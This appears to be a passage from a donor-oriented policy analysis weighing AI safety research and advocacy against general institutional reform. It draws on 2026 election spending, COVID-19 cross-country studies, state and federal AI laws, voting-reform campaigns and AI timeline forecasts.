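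The advice to back proposals outside existing political fights suits donors with small sums and technical proposals. Its weakness is that some of the most important decisions are already contested, such as whether Congress overrides state AI laws. And if an uncontested proposal begins to cost companies money, they will start to oppose it.

### The rival AI committees in 2026

Two opposing sides competed over AI policy in the 2026 midterm elections through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that override stricter state ones. It is funded mainly by the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, launched a few months later to counter Leading the Future's influence, according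 to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic gave Public First's parent group $20 million but barred it from spending the money on elections.

The Leading the Future network spent $37.6 million across 50 races, according to *Leading the Future*, a page in Citation Needed's political spending tracker. Citation Needed lists $23.3 million for Public First. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that all AI super PACs together spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress.

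Their largest clash was a Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores had co-written the state's RAISE Act, which regulates AI developers. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him. Stan reports that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, while Sledge gives a total of $21.3 million for both networks, which implies about $13 million from Public First. By either account, the networks spent roughly two-fifths of their $50.7 million in primary spending on this race. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

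The race-by-race account by White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, covers some of the later contests:

| Race | Money from AI groups | Result in November |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1–5.2 million, depending on the count, from Leading the Future for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Colorado, District 8 | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
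| North Carolina, District 1 | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout in the primary; $612,000 from the Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger regulation, against Buckhout in the general election | Buckhout lost |
| Alabama, District 2 | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts in the primary | Ricketts won |

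All five candidates named in the table are Republicans, and Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). The national swing could explain most of these results, including Public First's success in Colorado. To measure the money's effect, we would need to know how the same candidates would have done without it.

Win rates can mislead in the other direction. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, a network funded by the cryptocurrency industry, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The AI networks also avoided close contests. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. A dollar spent on a safe seat has almost no chance of changing who wins, although it may buy goodwill.

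Super PACs also spend money to frighten legislators who aren't in the race. If Leading the Future's attack on Bores discouraged other legislators from writing AI laws, Public First's support may have reassured some of them, even though Bores lost. The effect on other legislators could matter more than who won the seat, but nobody has measured it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

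The contest extends to the states. Meta put $45 million into one committee to fight state AI bills and another $65 million into two more, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). Together that is more than all the AI super PACs spent on Congress. Our donor's $1 million would be a small addition to the other side of that fight, and would do the most good on a bill or race that Meta had overlooked.

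### Whether AI safety can use its new money

Coefficient Giving provides the best evidence that returns in AI safety have not fallen much. Its technical AI safety team roughly tripled its staff in a year and increased its grants from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker there, reported that the good done per dollar stayed about the same. If returns were logarithmic, growth of that size across the whole field would have cut the value of the next dollar by more than two-thirds.

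If Hazell is right, the team had been short of people to assess projects, not of projects worth funding. But the grantmakers were judging their own grants, mostly before the results were in, and Coefficient Giving was trying to recruit more grantmakers. Grantmaking.ai also left endorsed projects unfunded, which is further evidence of unmet demand.

Money and people are also partial substitutes, and a shortage of one limits what the other can do. In the discussion of *Against neglectedness*, a reply from 80,000 Hours suggests this formula:

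effective resources = √(funding × talent)

Donations are set to rise about 3.3-fold between 2025 and 2026. If the supply of talent stayed the same, an extra dollar would achieve 55% of what it did before, while an extra worker would achieve 1.8 times as much. Talent is growing too, so the real changes should be smaller. The formula behind these estimates is only suggestive, but it explains how a field can be short of workers and have plenty of money at once.

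New money may also raise pay instead of increasing the amount of work done. At $200,000 a person, the donor's $1 million pays for five researchers at the testing group for a year. If the group has to match the $600,000 we assumed for researchers at AI companies, the same money pays for fewer than two. Hiring them could still be worthwhile if they would otherwise have made models more powerful, but not if they would have done the same safety work for a company.

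Rapid growth can leave a field worse off if the money disappears. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by a cryptocurrency fortune, began making large grants, and some people left their jobs to start AI safety projects. After the FTX exchange collapsed that November, more people were competing for roughly the old amount of funding.

### Research or advocacy

Some people in AI safety think research already has about as much money as it can use, and that new donors should pay for lobbying, advertising and election campaigns. They argue that companies can ignore safety research unless the law requires them to use it. They also point out that the AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the CAIS Action Fund, a group that lobbies for AI safety, spent $310,000. American law adds to the imbalance by barring private foundations such as Good Ventures from funding election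 campaigns and tightly limiting their support for lobbying, so individual donors can pay for things that the largest funder can't.

Advocacy can absorb more money quickly. A campaign can buy television time within days, while training a researcher takes years. But spending money is easier than using it to change a law. *The AI Doc*, a film meant to bring AI risk to a wide audience, earned about $713,000 at the American box office, or roughly 64,000 tickets. Supporters of advocacy blame its limited distribution and want films made for streaming services, but it may also be that few people wanted to watch it.

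Defenders of research can reply that Public First and Leading the Future spent millions against each other, while nobody spends millions to cancel out a new testing method. Without better tests, a law requiring testing may also achieve little. Critics worry that donors who made their fortunes at AI companies will favour research those companies like over campaigns to restrain them.

The main limit on research is the supply of capable people, and the main limit on advocacy is how strongly opponents respond. The donor can ask the testing group whom it would hire with the $1 million and where they work now. If the group already has good candidates and can't pay them, the size of the field's budget is a poor guide to what this gift would do. If it has had vacancies for a year, more money probably won't fill them. A lobbying group should be able to say which legislators are undecided and what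 the industry is likely to do once it notices the campaign.

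## Whether better institutions lower specific risks

The cost of improving government through the voting campaign matters to our donor only if better government lowers AI risk. Nobody can measure that effect on a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so the best available test is a different emergency. COVID-19 reached almost every country, and death rates differed greatly even between neighbours. In the first 21 months, Bulgaria lost more than 4 people per 1,000, while Turkey's death rate was less than half of Bulgaria's.

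### Preparedness, trust and corruption

The Global Health Security Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative helps to produce, and the World Health Organization's Joint External Evaluation both rated countries' readiness before the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States came first on the index. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), a study in The Lancet, tested whether such scores predicted how 177 countries fared between January 2020 and September 2021.

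The study first estimated what each country's infection rate, and the share of infected people who died, would have been if all countries were alike in factors such as climate, altitude, income and the age of the population. It then compared these adjusted rates with 28 measures of preparedness, health care, government and trust, one at a time. With 28 comparisons, one or two would probably look significant by luck at the usual threshold of 0.05, so the study divided that threshold by 28 and counted only results with p-values below 0.0018.

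| Measure | Fewer infections | Fewer deaths per infection |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness scores | no link | no link |
| Health-care capacity | no link | no link |
| Trust in other people | linked | no link |
| Trust in government | linked | no link |
| Low corruption | linked | no link |
| Government effectiveness, state fragility, electoral democracy, populism | no link | no link |

If the links are causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have reduced infections worldwide by 12.9% (plausible range 5.7% to 17.8%). Doing the same for trust in other people would have reduced them by 40.3% (24.3% to 51.4%). Among richer countries, those with more trust and less corruption also vaccinated more people.

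Bollyky and colleagues point out that their study wasn't designed to show causes. Countries where people trust one another also tend to have less inequality and less corruption, and testing one measure at a time can't separate their effects. The background factors left about 61% of the variation in infections unexplained. The infection figures are estimates based on deaths, hospital records and blood surveys.

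The period a study covers also affects its result. *Regional patterns of excess mortality in Germany during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that German states with more trust in institutions had fewer excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) in the first year, but larger increases in the following two. Perhaps the states that protected frail people in 2020 had more frail people still alive who could die later. A study that stopped after one year would have made trust look more protective than it was.

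### Correcting for age and uncounted deaths

Some early studies found that better-prepared countries did worse against COVID-19. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, a 2020 study, found a weak positive correlation of 0.31 between the index and reported COVID-19 deaths per million. But well-prepared countries tend to have older populations and to count their dead more completely.

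*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) estimated that high-income countries recorded about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths and sub-Saharan Africa about 9%. After correcting for this underreporting, age and income, it found that countries with a 10% higher preparedness score had death rates about 10% lower 300 days into their epidemics. The margin of error runs from no difference to about 20% lower.

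*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) had already made a similar correction for 183 countries. It divided each country's excess deaths by the number expected if people of each age had died at the American rate. A country with 20,000 excess deaths, where 10,000 would be expected at American rates, has a ratio of 2. Preparedness had a correlation of +0.11 with excess deaths before this adjustment and −0.39 after it. With income taken into account, a score five points higher on the 100-point index was associated with a ratio lower by 0.21, about 12% of the world average of 1.79.

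This result depends on whose death estimates we use. When Ledesma and colleagues replaced their main source with figures from the World Health Organization or The Economist, the link between the overall index and deaths disappeared. The sources differ most in poorly prepared countries, where few deaths are officially registered and modellers have to guess. Some of the researchers work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, so they have an interest in the index's reputation.

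Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided much of the guesswork by using only 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Countries with higher preparedness scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But the link was weaker, and in most years no longer significant, when they looked at advanced and emerging economies separately. They conclude that the scores mainly reflect a country's broader institutional and economic strength. Splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a real effect harder to detect, but a donor still has little reason to expect much from raising a country's score if the rest of its government stays the same.

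### The quality of government

The corrected studies give more support to good government generally than to pandemic plans. Government effectiveness had the strongest negative correlation with excess deaths (−0.60) of all the measures Ledesma and colleagues compared. It belongs to a group of measures covering political, social and economic conditions, which was the only group that still predicted fewer deaths with the other two sources of death estimates. The United States ranked first on preparedness, but 30th of 57 rich countries on those conditions and 41st on age-adjusted excess deaths. Its states followed different strategies, and federal rules delayed testing early on.

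This conflicts with the Lancet study, which found no significant link for government effectiveness. The two studies used different outcomes and adjusted for different factors, and with so many related measures, one can easily mask another's association with the outcome. Brown, Dattilo and Rockey (2025) tried to address this in *Explaining international differences in excess mortality due to Covid-19* by averaging over a very large number of statistical models, each with a different combination of explanatory variables, and giving more weight to those that fit the data better.

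Across 162 countries, Brown and colleagues found that the rule of law was one of the best predictors of fewer excess deaths in 2020. In their simpler analysis, countries that scored one standard deviation higher on rule of law had about 0.24 fewer deaths per 1,000 people, or 12,000 fewer in a country of 50 million. Accounting for each government's pandemic policies changed the result little, so they suspect that countries with stronger rule of law carried out their policies better. Countries with higher preparedness scores had more deaths, perhaps because countries at greater risk prepare more.

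The evidence that democracy lowers risk is mixed. In *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Martín-Martín, Correa and colleagues (2024) found that one more point on a ten-point democracy index was associated with 222 fewer excess deaths per million across 80 countries, which averaged 923 per million. One more point was associated with 327 fewer deaths per million for political culture, which includes public support for democracy, 203 fewer for how well government functions, and only 76 fewer for elections and pluralism. The small figure for elections is discouraging for the voting campaign, because elections are the part of democracy it would change. The sample included only ten authoritarian countries, because many others don't publish usable death records.

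Some researchers think autocracies handle emergencies better because they can impose restrictions quickly. Others reply that autocracies only appear to do better because they hide deaths. Martín-Martín and colleagues cite an estimate that if every country had been fully democratic, the world would have reported about 400,000 more COVID-19 deaths in the first year. An authoritarian government might likewise stop a dangerous AI project in a day, but it might also conceal an accident that other countries needed to know about.

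### What a pandemic can tell us about AI

These studies compare countries that have differed for generations. Denmark's trust grew out of its courts, schools, welfare state and history, so a donor can't buy the same trust for another country. But donors can sometimes fund work that builds trust in a particular response. During the Ebola epidemic, Liberia trained youth leaders, pastors and imams to visit households and find infected people, and Bollyky and colleagues credit such work with rebuilding public confidence. That programme was targeted, which makes it closer to AI-focused institutional work than to a new voting system.

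Geography weakens the comparison further. Every government had to manage COVID-19 at home, so a better health ministry in Portugal could save Portuguese lives. But advanced AI comes from a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, so a better Portuguese parliament could do little more than protect Portugal's hospitals from hackers and press for a treaty. The average effect of good government across 177 countries is therefore weak evidence about its effect in the United States and China, the two countries that matter most.

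Governments also got weekly feedback on COVID-19 from case and death counts, and could copy whatever worked elsewhere. If people lose control of an AI system, a government may not get a second attempt. Competent institutions succeed partly by correcting their mistakes, so their advantage may be smaller in such a crisis.

The evidence applies best to misuse. If someone used a model to design a virus that caused a pandemic, trust, honest courts and good administration should help about as much as they did in 2020. They should also help with slower problems, such as AI-assisted fraud or attacks on power grids. Their effect on how a company designs a model is much less certain.

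### Competence and aims

Institutions that get more done won't necessarily make the world safer. Lizka Vaintrob distinguishes work that helps institutions reach their goals from work that also considers what those goals are. In a rough model, the benefit from an institution is the value of its aims multiplied by the quality of its decisions and other factors, such as its power. If the aims score −2, raising decision quality from 3 to 4 lowers the result from −6 to −8.

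Vaintrob gives the example of a company that wants only to open giant factory farms. Better forecasts and planning would help it open more of them. Similarly, a reform that helps agencies buy software faster is good if a health ministry uses it to replace a failing computer system, but it increases one of the risks our donor wants to reduce if a security agency uses it to buy AI that tracks the government's opponents.

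Vaintrob puts voting reform in the first category because it turns voters' wishes into policy more accurately without changing them. If most voters want strict limits on AI and an unrepresentative legislature ignores them, voting reform should reduce risk. But if voters mainly want cheaper services and victory in a race with China, a more representative legislature may speed up development.

This worry has good replies. Most institutions exist to benefit somebody, and few set out to do harm. Better representation may also make war or authoritarian rule less likely, which would improve a government's aims as well as its methods. And well-meaning groups may adopt new decision-making tools first, because the people who build the tools tend to know those groups. Vaintrob accepts that these effects are possible but doubts that they are reliable, since a few very harmful institutions could outweigh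 many harmless ones. It is safer to choose institutions with good aims, or reforms that improve both aims and competence.

Improving an institution's aims without improving its competence can also backfire. If an animal welfare group is so clumsy that it turns the public against whatever it supports, persuading it to take up a more important cause will damage that cause. A legislature that starts to care about AI but can't write a workable law might similarly set back efforts to reduce AI risk.

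### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the American government showed how quickly it could act against an AI company. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that President Trump had delayed an order setting up voluntary reporting of advanced models, then signed a shorter one that ruled out mandatory licensing. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models were under export controls. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the controls blocked foreign governments, companies and individuals, and that Anthropic responded by cutting off all its customers.

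Accounts of the reasons differ. The White House called the ban "a last resort" after a trusted partner raised concerns, according to CEPA, a foreign policy think tank. The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and competes with it. Anthropic says it got a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Anthropic also described the problem as a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, no worse than the risks of models already on sale. The government later lifted the controls, and both models were back by 1 July.

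The government took two of the world's most powerful models off the market with one letter, which was an impressive display of state capacity. Anyone who fears a dangerous release should be glad it can do this. Anthropic itself has argued that governments should be able to block unsafe models, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

Whether a faster government makes anyone safer depends on how well it judges which models are dangerous. In an invented example, companies release 20 models, two of them dangerous. A government that blocks eight at random stops 0.8 dangerous models on average. If it becomes twice as fast and blocks 16, it stops 1.6 on average, along with 14.4 harmless ones. A government with good tests could catch both dangerous models by blocking only three. Our donor counts only AI risk, so needless bans matter less to them than to a customer.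 But these bans still increase risk if they deprive defenders of tools they need or discourage companies from disclosing what their models can do.

The government's aims are in doubt too. In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Transformer suspects that the June ban continued this feud. Nobody outside the government can confirm that, but Just Security also found it unclear why officials had singled out Anthropic. If the suspicion is right, the government used its power to punish a company for keeping a safeguard against the misuse of AI, and a more capable government could have punished it more effectively.

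Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether better institutions lower specific risks. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes the government's testing framework as secretive and "voluntary" in name only. If officials keep the details secret, outside researchers can't check whether the tests detect real dangers, and companies can't know in advance what would lead to a ban.

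Published standards, a chance to answer the evidence and an appeal to a court would address most of these complaints. They are part of the rule of law, which was among the better predictors in the COVID-19 studies. A donor could support them by funding general legal reform or, more directly, a campaign for a law on how the government blocks AI models.

Rich democracies can handle AI differently. Britain's AI testing institute is far better funded than its American counterpart and still publishes its findings. Particular laws, leaders and offices seem to explain more here than the type of government, though two countries are far too few to prove it.

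### How large the carry-over could be

The COVID-19 results let us check the invented value of c, the percentage of AI risk that 1% more general work would remove. Suppose that raising American trust in government to Denmark's level would cut AI risk by 12.9%, the same proportion as for infections. We then need to guess how much of the gap an extra dollar closes. It takes about 70 successive increases of 1% to double a budget, so if doubling democracy philanthropy closed 5% of the gap, c would be about 0.009 (12.9 × 0.05 / 70). The table also uses the larger figure for trust in other people:

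| Share of the gap closed by doubling democracy philanthropy (invented) | c if closing the whole gap cuts AI risk by 12.9% | c if it cuts AI risk by 40.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.009 | 0.03 |
| 25% | 0.05 | 0.14 |

Our earlier guess of 0.01 is well within this range. The 2026 break-even value of 0.16 is just outside it. To reach that value, doubling democracy philanthropy would have to close 28% of the gap on the larger estimate, or 86% on the smaller one.

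These figures are more likely to be too high than too low. The links with trust may not be causal, AI risk probably responds less to public trust than infections do, and reforms that increase competence without improving aims could make c negative. A range from slightly below zero to about 0.03 is reasonable for general work as a whole, and reaching 0.14 would require nearly every assumption to be favourable. The voting campaign belongs near the bottom of the range, because the evidence for electoral reform is weaker than for trust, honest administration or the rule of law. A project to strengthen courts or limit emergency powers in a country with leading AI developers could justify a higher figure.

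## What reforms have cost, how often they succeed and how long they take

A voting reform can reduce AI risk only if its campaign wins early enough for a legislature elected under the new rules to act on AI. Past reforms and AI laws give us some evidence about the chances of winning and the timing.

### Voting reform in the United States

American reformers have mostly campaigned for ranked-choice voting and open primaries. Under ranked-choice voting, people rank the candidates in order of preference. If nobody has a majority of first choices, officials eliminate the last-placed candidate, transfer those votes to each voter's next choice, and repeat until someone has a majority. In an open primary, candidates of all parties compete on one ballot, and the top few go on to the general election.

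In November 2024 seven states voted on one or both changes, and all seven rejected them. The figures come from Ballotpedia's *Results for ranked-choice voting (RCV) and electoral system ballot measures, 2024*:

| State | Proposal | Raised in support | Raised against | Voted yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | Top-five primary, ranked-choice voting | $29.0 million | $3.3 million | 47% |
| Montana | Top-four primary | $23.1 million | $0.04 million | 49% |
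| Colorado | Top-four primary, ranked-choice voting | $19.5 million | $0.6 million | 46% |
| Arizona | Open primary, possibly with ranked-choice voting | $17.0 million | $0.2 million | 41% |
| Oregon | Ranked-choice voting | $10.7 million | $0.01 million | 42% |
| Idaho | Top-four primary, ranked-choice voting | $5.6 million | $0.2 million | 30% |
| South Dakota | Top-two primary | $1.7 million | $0.1 million | 34% |
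| **Total** | | **$106.6 million** | **$4.4 million** | |

Supporters raised 24 times as much as opponents and still lost everywhere. Montana's measure failed by 12,827 votes, so the $23 million behind it changed nothing. Spending carries this risk when a reform delivers either all of its benefits or none. Nevada's constitution requires voters to approve such a measure twice, and they passed it with 53% in 2022 but rejected it in 2024.

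Some reformers blame their own methods for the losses. John Opdycke, who leads the advocacy group Open Primaries, said that some campaigns may have started too early and relied on advertising before they had enough local support, according to ABC News' *Voters rejected historic election reforms across the US*. Bailey (2026), in *Are Happy Days Here Again for Electoral Reform?*, argues that reformers could have avoided every loss by building coalitions for longer and choosing a proposal to suit each state. This claim benefits from hindsight, and building coalitions for longer would also make reform slower.

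Others blamed the timing, saying that a presidential election and long ballots had made voters wary of new ideas. But Massachusetts voters also rejected nonpartisan primaries in November 2026 (Smith 2026, *Mass. just tackled 9 ballot questions*). That was a midterm election in which Democrats did well nationally, though the state's ballot was also long, with nine questions.

Proposals to adopt ranked-choice voting do much better in cities. From 1965 to 2023, local voters approved 52 of 67, or 78%. In 2024 voters in Washington, D.C., approved one with 73% after a campaign that raised only $1.3 million. Deb Otis of FairVote, a group that promotes ranked-choice voting, told OPB in *Ballot measures to upend state election systems failed across the country* (2024) that campaigners in smaller places could do more than buy television time. These local wins are less useful to our donor, though, because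 few city councils have any say over AI.

### Keeping a reform after winning it

Alaskans adopted open primaries and ranked-choice voting in 2020 with 50.6% of the vote, and first used them in 2022. Opponents have tried twice to repeal the system. In 2024 its defenders raised $15.5 million and won by 743 votes. In 2026 they had raised another $10.5 million by late October, according to Alaska News' *No on 2 spends $2.1 million in about 10 days* (2026). With 97% of that year's ballots counted, 53.6% had voted to keep the system, as Sundlee (2026) reports in *Alaskans Vote to Keep Their Model Election System—Again*.

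Defending the reform has therefore cost about $26 million in a state that elects three of the 535 members of Congress. Local reforms can also be fragile. Between 1965 and 2023, voters approved four of the seven local proposals to repeal ranked-choice voting.

A new voting system doesn't necessarily elect different people. The Associated Press examined nearly 150 races in 2024 in places that allow ranked-choice voting. In 70% of them, someone won a majority of first choices, so officials didn't have to count the rankings. A candidate who trailed on first choices won in only three races, about 2% of the total.

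The seven states with campaigns in 2024 elect 46 members of Congress. If all seven measures had passed and changed the winner at that 2% rate, about one of those seats would have gone to someone else.

This probably underestimates the effect because it leaves out changes in who runs and how they campaign. Open primaries may also matter more than rankings. Sundlee reports that Alaskan incumbents now lose more often and that more races have at least three candidates. But Sundlee's employer, the Sightline Institute, supports the system, and Alaska is only one state. Larry Jacobs, a political scientist at the University of Minnesota, told the Associated Press that there is little evidence that ranked-choice voting reduces polarisation or negative campaigning.

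### Forecasting in intelligence agencies

After winning the IARPA tournament, Philip Tetlock's team became a commercial forecasting company, Good Judgment Inc. Governments have adopted forecasting less consistently. American intelligence agencies opened an internal prediction market for staff in 2010 and closed it in 2020. That same year, the British government started Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting platform for officials.

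Government analysts have used these methods for years, but it is hard to name a major decision that the methods changed. One obstacle, according to 80,000 Hours, is that reformers may not understand an organisation well enough to change it. A tournament can measure a forecast's accuracy, but to measure its value to the government, someone would have to find out whether a minister read it and what the minister would have done otherwise.

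### The Future Generations Commissioner in Wales

80,000 Hours mentions the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales as an attempt to represent people who can't yet vote. The Welsh government introduced the bill to create the post in 2014, the assembly passed it in 2015, and the first commissioner took office in 2016. Public bodies must consider the long-term effects of their decisions. The commissioner can review what they do and make recommendations, but can't overrule them.

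Supporters most often cite a planned motorway around Newport, which the commissioner opposed and the Welsh government cancelled in 2019. However, the First Minister gave the cost and the environmental damage as reasons, and many other people had objected to the road, so the commissioner's opposition may or may not have changed the decision.

The law also requires the Auditor General for Wales to examine whether public bodies consider the long term when they plan. Those audits can show whether officials follow the procedure, but not whether future people will be better off. The commissioner might still be a useful model for AI, since a legislature could have a similar office review how ministries use AI systems. An office without a veto would depend on ministers taking its advice seriously.

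### State laws on advanced AI

California's first attempt to regulate the most powerful AI models failed. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have made developers of the most expensive models test them for catastrophic dangers and keep the ability to shut them down, and it would have let the state sue over serious harm. The legislature passed it in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, objecting that it singled out large models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

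Some of the work on SB 1047 led to a later law despite the veto. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener drew on their report for a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It took effect in January 2026, just under two years after Wiener introduced SB 1047. The law requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns about such risks.

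New York's RAISE Act took about as long. Its sponsors introduced it in March 2025, and the legislature passed it in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to changes that brought it closer to California's law. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

No reliable total exists for what supporters spent on any of these bills. If twenty people had worked full-time for two years, at our assumed cost of $200,000 per person per year, they would have cost $8 million, about half the cost of an average 2024 voting campaign. That estimate covers only lobbying staff. Supporters also relied on safety research that others had funded for years and on legislators who were already interested.

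How much credit they deserve depends on what would have happened without them. Leading developers had already promised to publish safety plans, so SB 53 partly turned a voluntary practice into a legal duty. That duty is valuable if a company later wants to break its promise, but it is a smaller change than making a careless developer start testing, which SB 1047 might have done.

### Federal bills

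Congress has not passed any comparable law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
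- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm other people.

None of them would override stronger state laws. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors of any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to introduce it again. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. Even if the next Congress passed it in December 2027, those measures wouldn't apply until the middle of 2029.

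### Comparing the track records

| Effort | Known cost | Time from proposal to effect | What changed | Credit due to the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven state voting measures, 2024 | $106.6 million | Never took effect | No election rules | None |
| Alaska's voting system, 2020 | $26 million to defend it | About 2 years from vote to first use | Open primaries and ranked ballots | Large: voters adopted and first kept it by tiny margins |
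| Washington, D.C., voting measure, 2024 | $1.3 million | About 2 years from the vote, with the primary reform still waiting | Ranked ballots | Moderate: easy win, little opposition |
| Massachusetts nonpartisan primaries, 2026 | No reliable figure | Never took effect | No election rules | None |
| Forecasting in intelligence agencies | No reliable total | Patchy use since 2010 | Some analysts make measurable forecasts | Clear for the method, unknown for decisions |
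| Future Generations Commissioner, Wales | No reliable total | 2 years from bill to office | A duty to consider the long term | Unclear: the government wanted the law |
| California SB 1047 | No reliable total | Vetoed after 7 months | Prepared the way for SB 53 | Some, through SB 53 |
| California SB 53 | No reliable total | 1 year, or 2 from SB 1047 | Safety plans and incident reports became compulsory | Moderate: companies had promised some of this |
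| New York RAISE Act | No reliable total | Just under 2 years | Similar duties from 2027 | Moderate: California acted first |
| Three federal proposals | No reliable total | Not yet law | Nothing so far | Too early to judge |

This list doesn't give a fair success rate for either AI laws or state voting reforms, although AI laws look more successful on it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are famous because they passed, and hardly anyone remembers the many AI bills that die in committee. The record of voting measures is more complete because Ballotpedia lists every state vote, but not the campaigns that gave up before reaching the ballot.

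Advocates' figures have the same problem. FairVote says ranked-choice voting was on course to win 36 of its last 38 city votes (Mantell, 2026, *Ranked Choice Voting Continues Momentum on Election Day 2026*), but campaigners choose which cities to try and are unlikely to pick one where they expect to lose. Wales is a selected case too. Israel also created a commissioner for future generations, in 2001, but let the post lapse after five years.

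The sample is also small. Ballotpedia's records cover nine statewide campaigns to adopt ranked-choice voting since 2002, counting Nevada's two votes as one campaign. Two, in Maine and Alaska, led to a lasting change. That is 22%, but two wins in nine are consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 3% to 60%.

With that warning, we can check our earlier guess that $1 million would raise the voting campaign's chance of winning by 2 percentage points. The seven campaigns of 2024 raised an average of $15.2 million each. If that buys a 22% chance of success, each $1 million buys about 1.5 points, so the guess was slightly high. This is an average, and the next $1 million may add much less in a campaign that already outspends its opponents 24 to 1.

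A law can also pass without lowering risk. SB 53 lowers risk if a developer improves its safety plan because outsiders will read it, or if officials respond well to an incident report. But a developer could publish a vague plan and carry on as before. Similarly, a voting reform could elect new legislators who vote the same way on AI as the old ones did. Donors who count laws passed are therefore measuring only an early step toward lowering risk.

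### Ord's argument about timing

Ord wrote about when to do each kind of work in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. The main reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the less we know about its form and what would help, so early work may address the wrong problem. Someone might also spend a decade on research that the AI industry would have done anyway.

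Four other effects can make early work more valuable:

- **Course setting:** a movement that is heading in the wrong direction wastes less if it changes direction early.
- **Self-improvement:** people and organisations that gain skills or influence early have longer to use them.
- **Growth:** an hour spent recruiting people could lead to a hundred hours of work later.
- **Serial depth:** some research has many stages, and nobody can start one stage before finishing the last.

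Ord concluded that early effort should go mostly to setting direction and building up people, money and influence, and that work on specific threats should come later. He thought it plausible that research on specific threats in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work to build up those resources could be worth ten times as much.

Events have partly supported this. The technology behind today's language models didn't exist in 2014, so a safety method designed for that year's AI systems might not apply to them. But Ord allowed for exceptions, because early research can show whether a risk is real, give the subject academic credibility and help with fundraising. One reply to the essay added that interesting research draws in people who want to do research, rather than the people who like talking that a movement gets if it only talks about research. It also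 said that movements can collapse and people can lose interest, which is a reason to do useful work before that happens.

Ord favoured general-purpose resources, such as money and political influence, because their owners can use them against whichever danger turns out to matter most. General institutional improvement fits this argument only in part. A donor who helps train fifty policy experts can later encourage them to work on a particular AI law, but a donor who helps change a voting system can't control what voters and legislators do with it.

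The advice also depends on how much time is left. In a 2014 essay, Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Ord's own median for transformative AI is now 2038, so half the time between the essay and that date has passed. By the essay's reasoning, specific work should get a larger share of effort now than in 2014.

### Current forecasts

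Forecasters disagree widely about when AI will transform the world, and most of them are individually uncertain as well. Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, an essay from March 2026, argues that planners should therefore use a wide range of dates instead of choosing between "short" and "long" timelines. Two of the forecasts below come from that essay. The other two are from November 2026, in Dwarkesh Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* and in a debate that Patel hosted, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*:

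| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030, with an 80% range from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Toby Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific progress | Median 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away |
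| Ege Erdil, researcher | Full automation | Median 2040 |

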